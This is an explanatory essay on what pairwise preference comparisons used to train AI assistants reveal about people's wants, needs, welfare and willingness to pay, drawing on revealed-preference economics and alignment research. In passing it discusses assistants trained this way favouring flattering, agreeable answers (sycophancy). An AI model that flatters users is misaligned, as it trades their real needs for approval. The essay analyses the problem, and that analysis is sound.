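# What human preference comparisons reveal about needs and willingness to pay

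## Preference comparisons, needs and willingness to pay

Companies that build AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude train them partly on human judgments of their answers. These judgments are usually preference comparisons, in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Developers collect many such picks, fit a statistical model to them, and adjust the assistant to produce more answers of the kind people picked. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its appeal is largely practical, because few people can write a good poem on demand or give one a meaningful mark out of a hundred, but most can tell which of two poems they like better. In *Lecture 8*, part of a course on these training methods, Lambert gives this as the reason for collecting comparisons.

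It is less clear whether the picks show what people need, what is good for them, or what they would pay for. These can differ within a single conversation. Suppose Maria asks an assistant whether she should quit her job next week. She picks answer A, which praises her courage and encourages her to trust her instincts. Answer B asked how many months of rent her savings would cover and whether she had another offer.

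### From a pick to a trained assistant

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described what became the standard procedure. They worked at OpenAI and started from GPT-3, a language model that predicts how a text continues and has no particular tendency to do what a user asks. About 40 contractors wrote model answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. To save time in the next stage, each contractor ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to a prompt from best to worst. The researchers then split each ranking into pairs, six for four answers and 36 for nine, and discarded ties. This stage covered about 33,000 prompts.

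ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers side by side, and Anthropic's early annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale with no neutral midpoint. According to Lambert, almost everyone reduces such grades to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so the recorded strength of the preference usually goes unused.

The pairs serve to train a reward model, a second language model that takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number, the score r. A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 connects scores to picks:

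P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here P(A over B) is the chance that a person picks A, and it depends only on the gap between the two scores. The chance is 50% when the scores are equal and 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, when A scores 1 higher. The gap can also be calculated from the picks. If people pick A 90% of the time, the odds are nine to one, and the gap is the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. During training, the penalty for each recorded pick is minus the logarithm of the probability the reward model gave that pick. When the gap is 1, the penalty is 0.31 if the annotator picked the higher-scoring answer and 1.31 if the annotator picked the other. Training adjusts the scores to make the total penalty small. Adding 5 to every score would leave every gap unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the example answers the contractors had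 written averaged zero.

In the last stage, the assistant writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No human judges these answers. The algorithm also subtracts a penalty when the assistant drifts from the model that imitated the contractors. Without this penalty, the assistant tends to produce degenerate text that scores well. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026), the ideal result of this trade-off is that an answer's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by exp(r/λ), where r is the reward model's score and λ is the weight on the penalty.

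Suppose two answers, A and B, start out equally likely, and A scores 1 point higher, so that 73% of people pick it. If λ is 1, the trained assistant gives answer A 73% of the time, matching the split among people. If λ is 0.5, it gives A 88% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues used 0.02, at which the ideal assistant would practically always give A. A real training run may not reach that ideal, but it can still turn a preference that about a quarter of people do not share into the assistant's standard behaviour.

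The method worked very well when judged by preference comparisons, the same kind of data used in training. The contractors preferred answers from the largest trained model to those of the original GPT-3 85% of the time, and they preferred even a trained model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. The trained models also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common falsehoods. The contractors' choices therefore seem to have carried some information about accuracy as well as appeal, though the example answers the contractors wrote may account for part of the gain.

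### Who does the choosing

A preference comparison shows only what the person who made it preferred, and that person is often not the one who needed the answer. Annotators are hired to make comparisons and follow written instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness first while producing the training data. For the final evaluations, the instructions said that truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more than helpfulness in most tasks, especially in high-stakes areas such as medical or legal advice. The same annotator could therefore follow the instructions correctly and still favour different answers to Maria's question at different points in the project. Under the evaluation rules, answer B looks like the better choice, even though Maria picked A.

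The annotator also knows very little about Maria. Ouyang and colleagues note that their contractors had not written the prompts and could not see the setting in which anyone would read the answer, so a contractor's guess about what a user intended could be wrong. At one stage they asked contractors to mark answers as potentially harmful, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would use the text. They say the data represent the preferences of a particular group of paid workers, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia, who followed rules that OpenAI's researchers wrote. The workers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A separate group of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, favoured the trained models at about the same rate, so the result does not depend on the tastes of the original 40, although both groups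 were judging answers as paid work.

On the public comparison site Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, visitors write their own prompts, read answers from two anonymous models and vote. Arena's *How It Works* asks them to decide which answer "best fits your needs". Arena's *FAQ* says that the site counts only votes cast before it reveals the models' names, and ranks the models from these votes using the Bradley–Terry model. Visitors have a clear advantage over annotators because they know what they meant by the prompt. But their votes may not measure their needs, even though the instructions use that word. Someone who types in Maria's question may have no job to quit and may only be curious about how two models handle it.

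Visitors also don't resemble the general public. In *compar:IA*, Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) describe a similar site that the French government runs, which had gathered over 250,000 votes from unpaid volunteers by February 2026. About 32% of its prompts concerned science, technology and education, probably because schools and universities use the site heavily. Termignon and colleagues warn that self-selection affects the rankings. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) suggests that some votes may be close to random, because free access to models attracts people to open sites and nothing rewards them for voting carefully. This is a hypothesis, and the paper gives no count of careless voters.

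Evidence suggests that most votes are better than that. For *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the site's founding paper, experts rejudged a random sample of comparisons, checking facts with a search engine. They agreed with the visitors 72% to 83% of the time. Experts agreed with each other 5 to 10 percentage points more often, and the paper attributes most of this gap to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. So the votes carry information about quality, but less where quality takes effort to check.

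The last group of choosers is users like Maria, who rate answers in their own conversations. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and side-by-side preferences among the things the company looks at when it tries out a new model on a small share of users. (A thumbs-up concerns one answer, so it is not strictly a preference comparison.) Of all the choosers, only the user has to live with the advice, and only she knows her savings and her employer. She can speak for her own wants better than anyone. But she normally chooses when she reads the answer, before she has acted on it, and OpenAI concedes that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. Lambert still considers it an open question whether labels from paid work carry over to end users at all.

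### What Maria wants, needs and would pay for

When Maria picks answer A, she wants encouragement. A want here is a desire she has at that moment. A need is something without which a person is harmed or cannot live a decent life, whether or not they want it or would pay for it. If Maria's savings would last three weeks, she needs the question in answer B, because without it she may not be able to pay her rent by the end of next month. Welfare is broader than either and means how well her life goes for her. It includes the rent, the relief of leaving a job she hates, and the small pleasure of hearing that she is brave.

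If Maria instead had enough savings for two years and a manager who bullied her, the push from answer A might leave her better off than more caution would. In both cases, the developer receives the same record, that she preferred A to B.

The word "value" is especially confusing here. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) observe in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* that a value in reinforcement learning is a number that an algorithm updates, whereas a human value usually means a moral or ethical principle, and that writing on RLHF mixes the two. They similarly object that engineers treat a reward as a stable function of the situation, while human preferences change with experience. In the ordinary sense, Maria values what she considers important on reflection. She may well value honesty in her advisers and still pick the flattering answer. If a survey asked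 what she looks for in an assistant, she might say she wants frank advice. That would be a stated preference, one that a person reports when asked. It would conflict with her pick, and the conflict alone would not show which is the better guide to her welfare.

Willingness to pay is the most money a person would give up to get something. Say Maria would pay three dollars for answer A and fifty cents for answer B, which she finds of little use. These amounts depend on her income as well as her desires. After she quits her job and her salary stops, she may be willing to pay less for advice about money, even though that is when she needs it most. Willingness to pay is therefore poor evidence of whether a person needs something.

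In ordinary labelling, nobody pays for the answers. Maria can go on reading both whichever one she picks, so she gives up nothing by choosing, and her comparison is not a price. Contractors do earn wages for labelling. Lambert puts a typical contract for human data at about $500,000, and reports that in 2026 Arena's income reached a rate of about $100 million a year after it began selling evaluations to businesses. These are prices for the records of people's choices, and they show what the records are worth to developers. A user's subscription is closer to a price for answers, but it buys the whole service, and the fee is the same whichever answer she clicks on. The paying customer also may not be the user. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of a business that wants a model to keep people on its platform for as long as possible, which the people themselves may not want.

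Maria's pick also lacks a magnitude. It is ordinal: it shows which option she ranked higher. The three dollars and the fifty cents are cardinal, because they also show by how much, at least in money. Bradley–Terry scores look cardinal, but the unit is the logarithm of the odds that people pick one answer over another. If nine people in ten pick A, the gap is 2.2 whether they would each pay a cent more for A or a hundred dollars more. (How much a developer can recover from such data under stronger assumptions is a mathematical question in its own right.)

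Choosing the better of two answers doesn't show whether that answer was good enough. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) measured how much this can matter, using votes from Arena, where voters could also mark both answers as bad. They studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed. In the fourteen pairs that voters judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Yet among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when most of the voting took place. A developer who looked only at which model won would have missed that voters were growing less satisfied. The researchers attribute the change to rising standards, and they find it both within the same voters over time and among newcomers. They identify voters by network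 address, which several people can share, so the evidence about individuals is a little weaker than the evidence about voters as a whole.

On the least demanding reading, a preference comparison shows that answer A appealed more than answer B to the person who chose, under the instructions they had at the time. Treating the choice as evidence of what Maria wants means assuming that she made it herself and was paying attention. Estimating her willingness to pay requires information about money, which the comparison does not contain. Inferring her welfare or needs takes stronger assumptions, since she would have to foresee what each answer would lead to and choose on that basis. Economists who infer preferences from choices rely on conditions of this general kind. Rawat accordingly holds that training on preferences is not welfare analysis unless the learned score has a structural interpretation,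 which means an explicit account of how the score relates to what the chooser is after.

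## The argument from choices to preferences and welfare

A developer who takes Maria's choice of answer A as a sign that it was good for her relies on an argument that economists have used and disputed since the 1930s. The argument has three steps, and each can fail even if the others hold. First, people's choices reveal their preferences. Second, satisfying a person's preferences makes her life go better. Third, her needs are part of how well her life goes, so whatever serves her welfare also serves her needs.

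### The weak axiom

In *A Note on the Pure Theory of Consumer's Behaviour* (1938), the economist Paul Samuelson laid the ground for the claim that choices reveal preferences. At the time, economists explained purchases by utility, a quantity of satisfaction that nobody could measure with much certainty. Samuelson wanted a theory "freed from any vestigial traces of the utility concept". He started from what people buy and assumed one condition, which economists now call the weak axiom of revealed preference. If a person buys bundle a when she could have afforded a different bundle b, she never buys b when she can afford a. In symbols, let p be the prices at which she buys a, and q the prices at which she buys b. If p·b ≤ p·a, then q·a > q·b.

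Suppose Maria spends $10 a week on hot drinks. In the first week a coffee costs $2 and a tea $1, and she buys four coffees and two teas, although two coffees and four teas would have cost only $8. In the second week the prices swap, and she buys two coffees and four teas, although her earlier bundle would now cost only $8. Each week she turned down the bundle she chose in the other week, so no fixed ranking of the two fits both purchases. Her tastes may have changed, which is not irrational, but the axiom does not allow for that.

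*Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory takes choice as basic and treats a preference ordering as a formal representation of choices. Earlier theories instead derived choice from preference.

The axiom also applies to menus without prices. Someone who picks A from a menu that includes B should not pick B from another menu that includes A. Preference comparisons hardly test this, because every menu contains two answers, and an annotator who sees each pair once cannot break the rule. She could still pick A over B, B over C and C over A, which violates a stronger version of the axiom. The contractors whom Ouyang and colleagues hired could not produce such a cycle within a prompt, because they ranked all the answers at once. Since the format guarantees much of the consistency in such data, that consistency is poor evidence that the contractors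 had stable preferences.

### Menus, manners and beliefs

The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen doubted that choice could be basic in this way. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), he argued that economists trust the weak axiom much more because it sounds reasonable as a claim about preferences than because anyone has checked it against behaviour. He also used the example of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both get shorter sentences if neither confesses than if both do. If both stay silent because they follow a moral code, an observer who infers preferences from behaviour would conclude that each cares about the other's sentence, even though each may care only about his own.

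Twenty years later, in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, Sen (1993) went further and called the idea of consistency within choices confused. He argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In his best-known example, a dinner guest politely takes nothing from a fruit basket with one apple left, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. This breaks the weak axiom, because she picks nothing over the apple from the smaller menu and the apple over nothing from the larger one. Her choices still make sense, because she is following the norm against taking the last apple.

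People can also learn something from the options they are offered. In an older example from Luce and Raiffa, a diner orders chicken when the restaurant offers chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also offers frog's legs. He may infer from the frog's legs that the kitchen is good enough to trust with a steak. Similarly, when Maria reads two answers side by side, answer B's question about rent may make her notice what answer A left out, and she might then judge A differently than if she had read it alone. She normally sees one answer at a time, so her choice between two may not predict how she would judge either one alone.

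Defenders of the axiom can reply that "the last apple" and "one of two apples" are different options. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* follows the economist Kenneth Arrow in requiring the description of an option to include everything that matters to the person. With options described this way, the guest's choices no longer contradict each other. But whoever writes the description has to know already that politeness matters to her, and her choices alone do not show this. The reply therefore gives up the idea that choices can be interpreted without psychology. And if any change of menu may count as a change of option, no behaviour could violate the axiom.

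Choices also depend on beliefs. The philosopher Daniel Hausman gives the example of Romeo, who kills himself because he wrongly believes that Juliet is dead, although he would much rather live with her. Maria may likewise pick answer A because she thinks her savings will last a year. Hausman (2000), in *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, recommended abandoning the notion of revealed preference. He thought its defenders rightly wanted economics to be testable, but mistakenly concluded that it could not mention mental states. Berneman (2016), in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues that choices would not reveal preferences even if an observer knew the person's beliefs, because preference and belief together are not sufficient for a choice.

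Choices can still reveal preferences if we have a theory of the chooser's mistakes. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* describes a person who chooses which berries he will get for each result of a coin flip. After seeing six heads in a row, he chooses blueberries for tails and huckleberries for heads. After six tails in a row, he chooses the reverse. If he commits the gambler's fallacy, he expects the coin to change sides, so each time he is attaching blueberries to the result he thinks is likelier. We can then infer that he prefers blueberries, though we could infer nothing about his taste in berries without a theory of his mistake.

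Some philosophers have recently revived a stricter view, that preferences are just patterns in choice behaviour. Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, argues against the revival and sets out the two usual objections. The first is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. The second is that people ordinarily cite preferences to explain why someone chose as she did, but a pattern in her choices does not cause the choices that make it up. If the stricter view is right, choices reveal preferences by definition, but then it is harder to see why giving Maria more of what fits the pattern should be good for her.

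### Telling wants from errors

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proved that behaviour alone, however much of it is observed, cannot reveal both what a person wants and how she goes wrong in pursuing it. The paper models an agent as a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and tries to infer the reward function and planner from it.

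Take the simplest case, in which Maria faces answers A and B and picks A. All of the following accounts predict that pick.

| Reward for A | Reward for B | How Maria chooses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | She takes the answer with the higher reward |
| −1 | 0 | She takes the answer with the lower reward |
| 0 | 0 | She takes A whatever the rewards are |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | She adds 1 to any answer that praises her, then takes the higher total |

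The first three rows apply the decompositions from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof to two options. The last row uses invented numbers to show the kind of account a friend of Maria's might give. In that account, B would serve Maria better, but A's praise raises A's total to 1.2, above B's 0.8.

Watching her make a thousand more choices would not show which account is right. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every situation. Even then, the account in the first row can give a reward of 1 to whatever she would pick in each situation and 0 to everything else. Any other reward function is also compatible with her behaviour, because it can be paired with a planner that ignores the rewards and produces the same behaviour.

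Scientists often choose the simpler of rival explanations for the same data, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it. Any account that fits Maria's behaviour contains enough information to reproduce it, so it cannot be much shorter than the shortest program that lists her picks. The accounts in the first three rows add only a few lines to that program, so they are close to the minimum length. Reversing both the rewards and the planner also adds very little. A preference for short programs therefore cannot distinguish a Maria who wants honest advice from one who wants the opposite and systematically chooses against her wishes.

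They also argue that the account most people would find reasonable is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is in each setting. They offer qualitative support for this conjecture but do not prove it. The results also assume a reasonable programming language, since one could invent a language in which the correct account is a single character long.

Two accounts of a person's preferences can predict the same choices and still differ in practice, because an assistant acts on those preferences. In physics, by contrast, theories that always make the same predictions are interchangeable in practice, as the post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out. Rewards in the paper lie between −1 and 1, so if answer A is worth −1 to Maria and B is worth 1, she could lose as much as 2 with an assistant that always gives her A. With an assistant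 that tossed a coin, she would lose at most 1 on average. A theorem that Armstrong and Mindermann take from Everitt and colleagues implies that, without assumptions about how behaviour relates to reward, no way of acting can guarantee a loss below half of the worst case.

Yet people routinely work out what others want, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions because observation alone cannot supply them. Training on preference comparisons relies on one such assumption. The Bradley–Terry model treats departures from the higher-scoring answer as random noise, so it counts a consistent bias towards praise as value. If Maria chose as in the last row of the table, with Bradley–Terry noise, she would pick A about 60% of the time. The fitted model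 would score A 0.4 higher than B, although B is worth 0.6 more to her.

### From preferences to welfare

Even a developer who knew Maria's preferences exactly would need a further reason to think that satisfying them made her better off. In *Rational Fools* (1977), Sen complained that economists give a person one preference ordering and expect it to represent his welfare, his idea of what should be done and his actual choices. He wrote that someone who had no use for these distinctions would be a bit of a fool. Peter and Schmid (2005), in *Symposium on Rationality and Commitment*, explain that the essay relies on a contrast between self-interest, sympathy and commitment. Sen's example, which *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) reproduces, is torture. If hearing that others are being tortured makes you ill, your concern is sympathy, and stopping the torture improves your own welfare. If you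 feel no worse but think torture is wrong and are ready to act against it, your concern is commitment. An observer may see the same act in both cases, but it reflects the person's own welfare only in the case of sympathy.

Much annotation resembles commitment more than self-interest. A contractor who chooses the more truthful medical answer because the instructions rank truthfulness first gains nothing from that answer, and may find the other one more pleasant to read. Her choice can be excellent evidence that the answer is truthful, but it isn't evidence of her welfare.

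*The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005), by Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, is an uncompromising defence of the economists. It argues that economics is about choice, and that evidence about feelings or brain activity can neither confirm nor refute its models. When an economist says that a policy improves someone's welfare, this means only that the person would choose it. The paper also holds that economists, unlike therapists, should not try to improve people's aims. This view is attractive because it keeps researchers from presenting their own opinions about how to live as findings. But under this definition, saying that answer A improves Maria's welfare means only that she would choose it, so a developer who adopts the definition cannot cite her choice as evidence that she will be able to pay her rent.

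John Harsanyi, another economist, kept the link between preference and welfare but changed which preferences count. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences, the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a suitable state of mind. He also excluded malicious preferences, such as sadism and envy, when adding up the good of society. If Maria would choose answer B once she had worked out that her savings would last three weeks, then she truly prefers B, and that judgment doesn't depend on anyone else's idea of a good life. But nobody observes fully informed preferences, so a developer has to estimate them, which requires the kind of assumption about error that Armstrong and Mindermann showed the data cannot provide.

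Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to stay closer to observed behaviour in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009). Their rule counts A as better than B for a person only if she never picks B when A is available, whatever the circumstances. Suppose Maria compares the two answers in the morning and in the evening, with each shown first. If she picks A every time, the rule counts A as better for her. If she picks whichever answer comes first, the rule ranks neither above the other. Bernheim and Rangel also let an analyst discard a choice when independent evidence shows that the person misunderstood her options.

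This cautious rule identifies unstable choices without anyone having to say what Maria ought to want, but it is less helpful with stable mistakes. If she picks the flattering answer in every condition, the rule ranks that answer higher until someone produces outside evidence that she misjudged it. The rule also requires repeated choices by the same person under varied conditions, which a developer who records one pick per pair does not have.

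### Needs, and who decides them

An assistant that satisfied Maria's informed and stable preferences might still fail to meet her needs. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the classic example in *Preference and Urgency* (1975) of a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man may care more about the monument than about food, but Scanlon argued that it does not follow that other people have as strong a reason to help him build it as to help him get enough to eat. The urgency of a claim depends on what the claim is for, and the strength of the person's desire does not settle it.

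The example concerns what others owe the man, and is compatible with letting him go hungry for his monument if he chooses to. But it shows that a measure of preference can fail to measure need, because a perfectly accurate record of his preferences would put the monument first. Recording how strong the preference is would only reinforce that ranking.

David Wiggins, in *Claims of Need* (1985), explained why needs and wants so easily differ. On his account, a person needs something only if going without it would harm them in any realistic and morally acceptable course of events, and whether it would depends on the world, not on what the person thinks. A woman with undiagnosed diabetes needs insulin even if she has never heard of it, though she can hardly want it under that name. Wiggins distinguished this from the looser sense in which someone needs $300 to buy a suit, which means only that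 buying the suit takes $300. An answer that Maria needs may therefore deal with something she does not know to ask about, and her comparison can reflect its importance only if she recognises it while reading.

One worry is that if choices do not settle what people need, somebody else has to decide, and may impose a personal or official view in the name of other people's good. The philosophers Ferenc Fehér, Agnes Heller and György Márkus called their 1983 study of Soviet-type societies *Dictatorship over Needs*. A company that decides what its users need can also be wrong about things they know about themselves. Maria, for example, knows that her manager bullies her and that her sister would lend her money. The company may also profit from its idea of her needs.

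Judgments about which choices are errors also vary. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite a study by Slovic and Tversky, whose participants disagreed about the rational answer to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. Any correction of Maria's choices for bias will therefore depend partly on who makes it and which arguments they have heard.

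The charge of paternalism is strongest when someone takes an option away. It is weaker against an assistant that asks Maria how long her savings will last and then helps her resign if she still wants to, because she keeps the decision and knows more when she makes it. A developer can't avoid judgment by deferring to the annotators' picks, because someone wrote their instructions and decided which two answers they would see. On one reading that Scanlon considered, judgments of urgency are standards that people with different tastes could accept as a basis for making claims on each other. His standard does not rest on one person's opinion of the man with the monument. This answers the charge of paternalism better than claiming special insight into the man's good, though it requires some process by which people actually come to agree.

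### The dispute among AI researchers

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at DeepMind, applied these arguments to the question of what AI systems should aim at. He compared six possible targets: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values. He cited Armstrong and Mindermann's result as an argument against revealed preferences, and added that behaviour is informative only about choices people actually face. It may therefore provide little information about rare situations such as emergencies, where good advice can matter most.

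Gabriel's main objection is that revealed preferences have no obvious authority over what an AI system ought to do. People prefer things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or impatience. They also have preferences about how others should live, and some of these are malicious. Finally, preferences adapt to hardship. Gabriel quotes Sen's observation that people who have had few opportunities may accept deprivation more easily than people raised in comfort. For example, someone whose doctors have always been brusque might be satisfied with a perfunctory medical answer that a patient used to better care would reject. Adaptation is the hardest of these problems to detect in comparison data because the choices can be stable, sincere and reasonably well informed.

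Informed preferences deal with some of these cases, but Gabriel notes that a fully informed person can still want to hurt herself or others. He views interests more favourably, meaning what is objectively good for a person, including health, shelter, education and social relationships. He claims that disagreement about these is fairly narrow, which partly answers the charge of paternalism. But theft may be in someone's interest, and knowing people's interests does not settle how to weigh one person's claim against another's. He concludes that AI systems should follow principles that people with different moral beliefs can endorse as fair. This makes a good part of the problem political rather than a matter of measurement, and preference comparisons cannot solve that part.

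Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, extended the criticism to the field's general reliance on preferences. They call the outlook preferentist and describe it by four theses:

- Human behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- Rational agents maximise expected utility, and developers should design and analyse AI systems by that standard.
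- A system aligned with one person acts to satisfy that person's preferences as far as possible.
- A system aligned with several people does the same for their combined preferences.

They say that these theses form a cluster and that most approaches to alignment assume two or more of them. Training on human feedback relies on the first thesis when it fits a reward model to people's choices.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to models that allow only for random noise in people's choices, partly for a reason familiar from behavioural economics. People depart from their best option systematically, for instance when the wording of a choice sways them, and such models will misread those choices. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose assuming instead that people make sensible use of limited time and attention. An observer could then give more weight to choices that followed longer thought, which they suggest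 may avoid the problem Armstrong and Mindermann found. If it does, that is because this is the kind of normative assumption Armstrong and Mindermann called for. The assumption could still mislead the observer when people think for a long time and reach a biased answer.

They also argue that preferences can be incomplete. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to a secure one without political freedom. She may prefer neither, yet not regard them as equally good. One sign of this is that a small improvement to one option, such as a slightly higher salary in the secure country, does not make her prefer it, as it would if she had regarded the two as equally good. A utility function cannot represent this, since any two numbers are either equal or unequal. Collection methods can hide it too. If an annotator must mark a preference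 on a scale without a midpoint, the record looks the same whether she had a preference or made one up to finish the task.

Even when a recorded choice reflects a real preference, it leaves out most of what produced that preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest modelling a decision in three stages, in which people evaluate the options by distinct values, weigh those values against each other where they can, and then decide. Maria might judge answer A kinder and answer B more honest, give kindness more weight because she has had a bad week, and pick A, but the record shows only that she picked A. A developer who wants to know what she would choose in a calmer week, or when more money is at stake, also needs to know how she judged the answers and weighed her values.

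The paper's overview covers the remaining theses more briefly. Expected utility theory does not determine which preferences are acceptable, and rational agents need not comply with it. A person's preferences change over time and conflict between contexts, so it is unclear which of them a system should match. Combining many people's preferences can hide disagreement and confuse an overall preference with a judgment about one standard. In labelling, a contractor who says that B is the more truthful answer has not said that she prefers B overall, yet both statements can end up in a dataset as "B chosen".

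Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that a general-purpose assistant should meet the standards of a good assistant, and that the people it affects should negotiate those standards. This would give Maria's assistant a reason to ask about her rent even if she reliably picks praise. The proposal again raises the question of who decides, in the hope that negotiation will answer it better than a company could alone. They describe the paper as a critical review and a research agenda, and do not claim to have a decisive argument for any one thesis.

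In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) examined how widespread this habit is. They started with that paper and three other influential ones, collected 576 papers that cited them between 2016 and 2024, and kept the 94 that dealt centrally with value alignment. Two of the researchers read each paper and answered a fixed set of questions about it. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a proxy for them, and only 9% based them on principles. Only 29 papers stated how many people had supplied the judgments.

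All four starting papers are about training assistants or other systems on human feedback, so a collection of papers that cite them was bound to lean towards preferences. The sample also stops at 2024. The readers agreed about 86% of the time on the preference question, but only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, which is not much better than chance given how common the answer "no" was. The figures are still good evidence that researchers in this widely cited part of the literature seldom explain how they get from preferences to values.

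Smart and colleagues also make the stronger claim that anyone who adopts preference optimisation is committed to believing that values are individual, unchanging and reducible to a single scale. But a researcher can fit one score to people's choices because it predicts them usefully, without holding that theory of value. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, trained on preference comparisons while denying that the result represented human values in any broad sense.

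## What comparison data can and cannot identify mathematically

A researcher who fits scores to choices only in order to predict them still has to know what the scores estimate. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, worked this out without assuming that people have scores in mind when they choose. They start from the records alone. For any two answers to the same prompt, the records determine the share of comparisons that A won:

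share(A over B) = (times A beat B) / (times A beat B + times B beat A)

With enough records, the share of comparisons in which people pick A over B approaches the probability that someone from the group making the comparisons picks A. If 73 in 100 people in that group pick answer A to Maria's question, the probability is 0.73, whatever their reasons. More comparisons of the same kind make the estimate of this probability more precise, but don't make it a measure of welfare.

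### When scores can represent choices

Pukdee and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce these probabilities exactly only if each answer can be assigned a positive number h such that the odds of A beating B equal h(A)/h(B). The score is then the logarithm of h. The odds must also multiply, so if A beats B by two to one and B beats C by two to one, A must beat C by four to one, or 80% of the time.

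People's choices need not follow this rule. Suppose people pick A over B, B over C and A over C, each by two to one. No set of scores reproduces all three figures, so training finds the scores whose predictions come closest. It measures closeness by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one set of probabilities stands in for another, and gives more weight to pairs that people compared more often. If all three pairs are equally common, the best scores predict 61% for A over B, 61% for B over C and 72% for A over C, when the observed figure is 67% for each. If people instead pick A over B, B over C and C over A, each by two to one, the closest fit gives all three answers the same score and so predicts an even split for every pair.

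More data does not remove such errors. Pukdee and colleagues trained models on artificial comparisons and altered some of the data to break the condition. With about 131,000 comparisons, predicted choice rates were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points for the altered data and 2.8 for data that satisfied the condition. The condition holds if a developer draws the chosen answers from one source and the rejected answers from another, independently for each prompt. It may fail if the developer makes each chosen answer by editing the rejected one.

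The size of a score gap also depends on how the developer builds the dataset. Developers often generate N answers to a prompt, have a person or a model pick the best, and pair it with a rejected answer. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, derived the resulting scores for a simplified version in which the rejected answer is newly drawn from the same source. The scores rank the answers correctly, but the gaps grow with N. When there are many possible answers, the gap between an answer at the 90th percentile and one at the median is about 0.6 for N = 2 and about 4.1 for N = 8. The gap is seven times larger even though the answers and people's preferences between them are the same.

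### How strongly one person prefers an answer

*Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no algorithm using only ordinal comparisons can always find the model a developer most prefers. Its example involves three prompts and two candidate models. On one prompt, the safer model corrects a dangerous medical error, which is worth 100 to the developer. On each of the other two, the more polished model has better spelling and style, which is worth 0.2. The polished model wins two of the three comparisons, but the safer model is better overall by 100 − 0.4, or 99.6.

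The proof uses two developers who agree about which answer is better on every prompt, so they produce identical datasets. One runs a health service and cares mostly about the medical prompt, while the other publishes poetry and cares mostly about style. An algorithm that receives the same data and the same two candidate models must return the same model to both developers, so one of them gets the wrong model, however many comparisons they supply. As in Armstrong and Mindermann's result about mistakes, different values lead to the same observations.

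The theorem assumes that the developers never choose at random. If their choices were somewhat random, choice rates could indicate how strong a preference is. In the Bradley–Terry model, people pick the better answer 73% of the time when the score gap is 1 and 99.3% of the time when it is 5. Whitfill and Slocum reply that an answer without an obvious spelling error and an answer without dangerous medical advice might both win nearly every time, though the second correction matters far more. The less important correction can even win more often, because choice rates also depend on how easily people notice a difference. Suppose 99% of people pick the answer without the spelling error, but only 70% pick the medically accurate one because the error is hard to spot. The spelling correction then has a score gap of 4.6, more than five times the medical correction's 0.85.

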